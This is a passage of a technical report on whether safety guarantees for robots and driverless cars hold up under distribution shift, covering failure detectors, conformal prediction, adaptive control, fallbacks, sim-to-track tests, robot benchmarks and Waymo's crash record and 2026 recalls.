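Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither quantity shows whether an image is unfamiliar. A network learns only the features it needs to tell its classes apart. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped heavily with those of cats. A detector based on feature distance ranked a dog as less familiar than an image from a known class only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

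Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not catch every error, because networks also make mistakes on familiar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector by using the true labels, and tested it with two types of network on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It missed a larger share when the images were altered in ways such as blurring or changing the brightness.

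Even a perfect shift detector rejects correct answers. In one example, doubling the brightness of the images reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected all of these images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. In the warehouse, a detector might reject harmless boxes because their colour is new, and miss a dangerously slippery floor because it looks like the old one.

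### Detectors trained to predict failure

Other detectors learn from runs that succeeded or failed. In *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), one network predicts what the robot's camera will show after its next planned actions, and a second turns these predictions into a failure score. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

Conformal prediction sets the detector's threshold from past successful runs. This limits the share of successful runs that cause a false alarm, provided that new runs come from the same distribution. It does not limit the share of failures that the detector misses. On three simulated benchmarks, the average of the detector's accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes was 94%, 80% and 78%. These figures use the threshold that worked best in testing and count any unfinished task as a failure, even if it was harmless.

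Failure detectors can become unreliable after a shift. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested one that reads the internal states of a robot arm's policy. The real test runs included new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For one policy, the detector scored 0.41, while an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. Adding runs with deliberate changes to the scene or the instructions raised the detector's score to 0.54, still below the score for constant alarms. For a second policy, the same additions raised it from 0.75 to 0.81, against 0.77 for constant alarms.

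Vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, also make many errors when they judge recordings of finished attempts. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors based on such models, some of them trained specifically to detect robot failures, on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best had a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing gives 50%. None exceeded 60% on assembly tasks in which success depends on parts making contact. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success, and for a safety monitor a missed failure is more dangerous than a false alarm.

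### How missed alarms enter the bound

Suppose an assumption fails in a share $q$ of scenarios at site B. The monitor misses a share $m$ of these violations and raises a false alarm in a share $a$ of the other scenarios. After an alarm the robot stops, and a share $s$ of these stops end in a collision. If $r_0$ is the limit on the failure rate while the assumption holds, then

$$r_B\le r_0+q\,m+s\,\big[q(1-m)+(1-q)\,a\big]$$

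The middle term counts every missed violation as a collision, because the proof no longer rules out collisions once its assumption fails. The last term counts collisions that follow an alarm, whether correct or false.

If the floor is too slippery in 1% of scenarios, the warehouse robot's limit without a monitor is about 1.09%, using $r_0=0.092\%$ from the simulator. The table shows what three monitors would achieve with the same assumptions if one stop in 200 ends in a collision.

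| Violations missed | False alarms | Added by missed violations | Added by stops | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.050 points | 0.015 points | 0.157% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.010 points | 0.104 points | 0.206% |
| 23% | 23% | 0.230 points | 0.118 points | 0.440% |

Only the first monitor meets the 0.2% requirement. The second misses fewer violations, but its false alarms cause so many stops that the robot fails. The third has the same balanced accuracy as the best model in *FailBench*.

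The company must measure these rates at site B, because a monitor can also perform differently there. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of violations, the company could stage 59 slippery floors and check that the monitor detects all of them. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one stop in 200 ends in a collision, the company would need 598 stops without a collision.

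### Prediction regions that adjust during operation

A robot can also correct its predictions as it works. In the earlier example, it draws a circle that should contain a worker's position one second later with 90% probability. Gibbs and Candès, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), give a rule that enlarges the region after a miss and shrinks it slightly after a success. If $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ is the rate that the robot currently uses to choose the circle, then

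$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. Below zero, the circle becomes infinitely large and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\gamma$. Adding up the adjustments over $T$ predictions therefore gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t\le\alpha T+\frac{\alpha_1+\gamma}{\gamma}$$

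This holds however the workers move and however large the shift is. With $\alpha=\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, the number of misses can exceed the target by at most 21, so the miss rate over 10,000 predictions is at most 10.21%.

But the first 23 circles can all miss. If the robot makes one prediction per second and has a worker in view a tenth of the time, these misses could span nearly its first four minutes at site B. The rule also controls only the average, so the circles may be correct for workers who walk in the open and wrong for those who step out from a blind corner.

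With a stricter target miss rate of 0.1% and the same $\gamma$, a single miss makes the circle infinite for about 800 predictions. The robot then meets its target largely because it cannot move near people. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much prediction error the long-run coverage constraint adds. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a bound for shorter periods, but turning it into a limit on the miss rate requires a Lipschitz assumption.

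### Controllers that hold the machine close to its model

An adaptive controller tries to remove the mismatch between the machine and its model. In one type, L1 adaptive control, the controller repeatedly compares the machine's measured state with a prediction. It estimates the unknown force that would explain the difference, filters out rapid changes in that estimate, and commands the motors to cancel the rest.

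*L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) extends this method to machines subject to random disturbances. Its controller keeps the distribution of the machine's state within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the model's distribution, and engineers can calculate $\rho$ before the machine runs.

Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, use this distance to plan safe paths. They add a second distance for errors in the predicted obstacles. In the simplest version, the planner considers the share $\beta$ of modelled cases that come closest to a collision, where $\beta$ is the permitted collision probability at each planning step. It requires the mean squared distance from a collision in those cases to be at least

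$$\frac{\rho^2}{\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is now the sum of the two distances. If $\rho$ is 4 centimetres and $\beta$ is 5%, the robot must keep a typical distance of 18 centimetres in its closest cases. For a permitted probability of 0.2%, this grows to 89 centimetres, which may be too much for a narrow aisle.

A simulated robot followed four paths among moving obstacles, with 100 runs for each. Its true motion included forces that the model left out. A failure could be a collision, a numerical breakdown or a step at which the planner found no safe plan. Without the adaptive part of the method, the robot failed in 24%, 86%, 8% and 44% of runs. With it, the failure rates were 0%, 0%, 0% and 1%, although according to the paper's text the method eliminated failures on all four paths.

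These results don't fully test the guarantee, because the researchers started from the proved distances and then tuned them for performance. The guarantee lapses whenever the planner finds no plan, and it assumes that obstacles don't react to the robot. It also assumes that the unknown forces vary smoothly with the robot's state and that the motors can cancel them. A heavier load may meet these conditions, but a wet floor may not, because a motor can't correct the robot's path if the wheels have lost grip.

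### Choosing a safe fallback

A monitor detects only the kinds of problem it measures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one that checks whether a policy's successive action plans agree with each other. It can catch erratic behaviour, but not a robot that moves consistently without making progress. The system therefore also includes a vision-language model that monitors video of the task. In the warehouse, a monitor that compares the robot's motion with its model's predictions may detect a slippery floor only after the wheels have started to slip.

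Once an alarm sounds, the system must respond safely. Zheng and colleagues list options including a mode with less autonomy, a restricted working area, a request for human help and a more cautious controller. Ruchkin and colleagues leave the choice of response open, and point out that the system must identify why its confidence fell as well as notice the drop.

The condition that triggers the alarm can also make the fallback unsafe. If the alarm is for poor grip, the robot may hit a worker even though its emergency stop was proved safe at site A, because it needs twice the distance to stop on site B's smoother floor. If the monitor takes half a second to react, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 75 centimetres before it starts to brake.

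Stopping can be dangerous even when the brakes work. A forklift may hit a stopped robot, or the robot may block an escape route. A driverless car that stops in a fast traffic lane can cause a crash, and a drone that stops its motors in flight falls.

Slowing down may be a better fallback for the warehouse robot. At 0.5 metres per second, it stops within 13 centimetres even on the smoother floor. But slowing to that speed from 1.5 metres per second takes a metre on that floor, so the alarm must come before a worker steps out. The company could avoid relying on an early alarm by starting the robot at the lower speed and raising it only after measuring the floor.

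## How well have results held up when systems moved?

Two of the verified racing-car networks described earlier crashed in nearly every run when the hallway had shiny walls, although the proofs about them were correct. Larger records of how systems perform in new settings come from a test track, a benchmark for robot models and the public roads of several American cities.

### From the simulator to the test track

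In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a driverless Lincoln sedan in a simulator and repeated some of the tests on a track in California. They had built a 3D copy of the track from laser scans and photographs. In every test the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian walked into the road, hesitated and walked on. The tests differed only in the pedestrian's timing and how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian.

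About 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The team chose seven tests for the track and ran them 23 times, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in the simulator | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

The track results matched the simulator's in 62.5% of the runs of tests that were unsafe in simulation and 93.3% of the runs of those that were safe. In one run, the car hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second.

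The simulator was clearly useful for finding dangerous tests. But the one unsafe run among the 15 that were supposed to be safe matters more for a bound on the failure rate than the five confirmed failures, because 98% of the simulated runs were safe. If one in 15 of those were unsafe on the track, the failure rate there would be about 7.8%, nearly four times the simulated rate. This estimate is probably too high, since the unsafe run came from a test the team had picked because it was close to failure. The five runs of clearly safe tests are too few to show how much too high, because even with no failures they only limit the failure rate for such tests to 45% at 95% confidence.

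Repeated runs of the same test also differed a lot. In one test, the closest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Part of the variation arose because somebody had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four of the runs again using the timings recorded on the track. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two paths in metres or seconds. The real paths were between 5 and 11 units from the simulated ones, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by about 1 to 4.

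If this distance had a known limit, engineers could carry a safety proof from the simulator to the track. With a deviation of up to 5 metres, the simulated car would have to stay at least 7.5 metres from the pedestrian to guarantee the required 2.5 metres on the track. But the simulated clearance did not exceed 6 metres in any of the seven tests. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees by itself.

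The car ran driving software from January 2019, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. The more recent *Sim2Val* simulations closely matched real drives at intersections, but they used recordings of those drives, which made a match easier to achieve than it would be when predicting a new drive.

### Robot models under altered conditions

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) measures how well robot models perform on changed versions of familiar tasks. It builds on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup into a basket. Many models now complete more than 90% of the original tasks. The new benchmark adds 22 static shifts, which are in place before a run starts, and 20 runtime shifts, which begin during it.

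Researchers tested 17 models on eight tasks. Success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% without a shift, from 33.9% to 71.2% under static shifts, and from 35.3% to 81.8% under runtime shifts. Static shifts lowered success rates by an average of 32 percentage points, and runtime shifts by 26.5.

The table gives the average success rate of the 17 models for each category of shift.

| Category | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
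|---|---|---|
| No shift | 89% | 89% |
| Task conditions, such as a moved object or a blocked path | 45% | 43% |
| Environment | 74% | 63% |
| Observation | 47% | 78% |
| Execution of actions | 10% | 79% |
| State of the robot | 70% | 58% |
| Wording of the instruction | 87% | 89% |

The shifts in the two columns don't match. For example, a camera change counts as "observation" if it happens before the run and as "environment" if it happens during the run.

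Success rates were lowest under the only static shift in the execution category, where 15 of the 17 models succeeded in at most 5% of runs. The other two, X-VLA and LingBot-VA, succeeded in 72% and 87%. The same shift can therefore have little effect on one policy and make another fail almost completely. Success rates without a shift also did not reliably predict success rates under one. FastWAM completed 97.8% of the original tasks and $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 93.3%, but under static shifts FastWAM fell to 55.9% and $\pi_{0.5}$ only to 66.7%.

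Some failures suggest that the models had learned a routine instead of the task. The models still made the grasping motion after the researchers had removed the object, and they moved in nearly the same way when given a meaningless instruction. The researchers caution that these observations don't prove memorisation.

The timing of a change mattered too. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the object's target location moved before the start, but in only 29.2% when it moved during the run. The pattern reversed for camera changes, with success in 6.3% of runs when the change came before the start and 60.8% when it came during the run. A company that tests its warehouse robot only with the camera already out of position therefore learns little about how the robot will perform if someone knocks the camera during a delivery.

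The most surprising result came from combining shifts. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 87.5% of runs under one shift and 99.2% under another. If the two caused failures independently, it would succeed in about 87% of runs with both, but it succeeded in only 12.9%. The four other models in this test also scored between 9% and 13%. Since there were eight tasks, the combination may have made seven of them nearly impossible. Even so, engineers cannot multiply success rates from separate tests to get an error bound for a site where several things change together.

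In the benchmark, when the robot paused after a runtime shift, success rose by 19 to 28 percentage points for four models but fell by 16 points for a fifth, so pausing is evidently not a safe default fallback for every policy.

Training on altered tasks helped with some changes much more than others. Retraining $\pi_{0.5}$ on eight altered tasks, with ten demonstrations each, raised its average success on different tasks from 47.9% to 70.1% across five families of shifts. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a changed camera.

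Nobody had verified the models in these tests beforehand, so the losses don't contradict any proved bound. The tests also measure unfinished tasks, which usually hurt nobody. They do show how large an ordinary change can be. After a camera moves, for example, every image is new, so a density-ratio bound on the failure rate is useless.

### Driverless cars in five cities

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has a much longer real-world record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas below. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city its cars drive. In that comparison, its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

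| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The crash rates themselves are more informative about transfer than the reductions are. The highest of Waymo's five rates is only about 1.7 times the lowest, while the highest human rate is 3.4 times the lowest. Using the Phoenix rate to predict the others would have produced the largest error in Los Angeles, where the rate is about 1.5 times as high.

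This is encouraging, but the factor of one and a half is known only in hindsight. It could not have been predicted from human crash rates, which are more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate is only 1.2 times as high. In Los Angeles, the human rate is 1.3 times the Phoenix rate and Waymo's is 1.5 times, although chance could explain that difference. Atlanta's rate is based on only about seven crashes, so at 95% confidence the true rate there could be as high as 1.5 per million miles. Each figure also combines several years of software versions, so the table doesn't show how one unchanged policy performed from city to city.

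The comparison has other limits, most of which Waymo states. It covers only surface streets, because the cars have driven too few miles on freeways. The cars have also driven too few miles to compare deaths. Even if they had caused none, their total would be just under the 275 million miles that the zero-failure rule requires. Police never hear about many human crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards, using a national estimate that may not fit every city.

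Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in the four areas other than Atlanta. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but more in Austin. This is compatible with the 84% reduction in the table, which covers a longer period and counts only crashes with injuries. The result for a single city can therefore depend on what counts as a failure.

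### How Waymo enters a new city

Waymo's announcements describe a gradual entry. The cars first drive with a specialist on board, then without one. The driverless cars carry only employees at first, then invited riders, and finally the general public. In Dallas, Waymo carried nearly 150,000 invited riders between February and August 2026 before it opened the service to everyone. Waymo treats freeways as a separate step and tests driverless cars on them before offering public rides there. It also brings the specialist back when it changes vehicles, as it did with the Hyundai cars it began to drive autonomously in 2026.

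Suppose the Dallas riders travelled 10 miles each, or 1.5 million miles in total. If nobody had been injured, the rate of injury crashes would be below about 2 per million miles at 95% confidence. That distance is enough to detect a car that does far worse in Dallas than elsewhere, but not to confirm the average of 0.67 per million miles from the five older areas, because at that rate one would expect only one crash in 1.5 million miles.

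Before each software release, Waymo also compares results from several kinds of tests with acceptance criteria. It assembles the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Waymo writes that good results on the road build confidence that the same process will work in new areas. Neither its safety results nor its announcements of new cities give a numerical limit on the crash rate in a city it has not yet entered, so they do not provide a formal transfer bound.

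The old record would support such a bound better for some cities than others. Waymo notes that its current cities get hardly any snow, but in July 2026 it was preparing driverless service in Denver, where snow is common. It also plans to start in London and Singapore, where people drive on the left. The first 271 million miles contain almost no snow or left-hand traffic, so the company needs new tests, or a reason to believe the cars will handle these conditions as well as the old ones.

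### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones in areas where the company already operated. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes 13 cases in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software failed to recognise the zone or gave priority to avoiding another hazard.

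Waymo restricted freeway driving and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. New software recognized construction zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began restoring freeway service on June 25.

The problem came back with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software again on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered closed lanes.

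California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on November 11 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

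On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of the month. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer before something briefly blocked its view of them (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)).

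A similar case occurred on surface streets in September 2025, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo issued new software. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations happened after it.

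### A good average and a repeated failure

The closed-lane failures are consistent with the 82% reduction. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. They also happened on freeways, which the comparison leaves out. Even a count that included every road and every kind of failure could be low overall while the cars handled one rare scenario badly.

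If blind-corner encounters make up 1% of the warehouse robot's scenarios at site A and cause all 4 collisions, the robot passes with an overall collision rate of 0.04%, although it hits somebody in 4% of these encounters. The overall rate is the sum $\sum b_i q_i$, where $b_i$ is again the share of scenarios of type $i$ and $q_i$ is the failure rate within that type, so it can be low even when one $q_i$ is high. At a site where blind-corner encounters make up 5% of scenarios, the same robot would reach the 0.2% limit without any change in its behaviour.

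Waymo's average supports a bound only for the past mix of streets and traffic. Its cars had about 182 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. If the crashes were independent and conditions stayed the same, the rate would be below about 0.76 per million miles at 95% confidence. The bound doesn't apply to a mix that includes far more of a scenario the cars handle badly. Even on surface streets, the reduction in crashes varies by type, from 96% at intersections to 48% for front-to-rear collisions between vehicles.

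The closed-lane incidents show that one $q_i$ is not zero, but not how large it is. Estimating it also requires the number of closures that the cars passed correctly, and NHTSA's report lists the 13 spring incidents without that number. The failure rate would be 1% if the cars met 1,300 closures and 0.01% if they met 130,000.

All 13 spring incidents fell on three days. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 13 incidents may be closer to three independent failures.

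Each software update requires new evidence that $q_i$ is small. To show at 95% confidence that the updated cars fail at fewer than 1% of closures, Waymo would need 299 independent closures without an incident. Ordinary driving may provide these slowly, so it would make sense to stage many on a test track. Simulated closures alone could miss some failures, as the 2020 track tests show.

Keeping the cars off freeways is a cruder remedy, but its effect on the sum is easier to establish because it sets $b_i$ to zero for closed freeway lanes, whatever $q_i$ is. The restriction also means Waymo loses the freeway driving that could show whether its next fix works.
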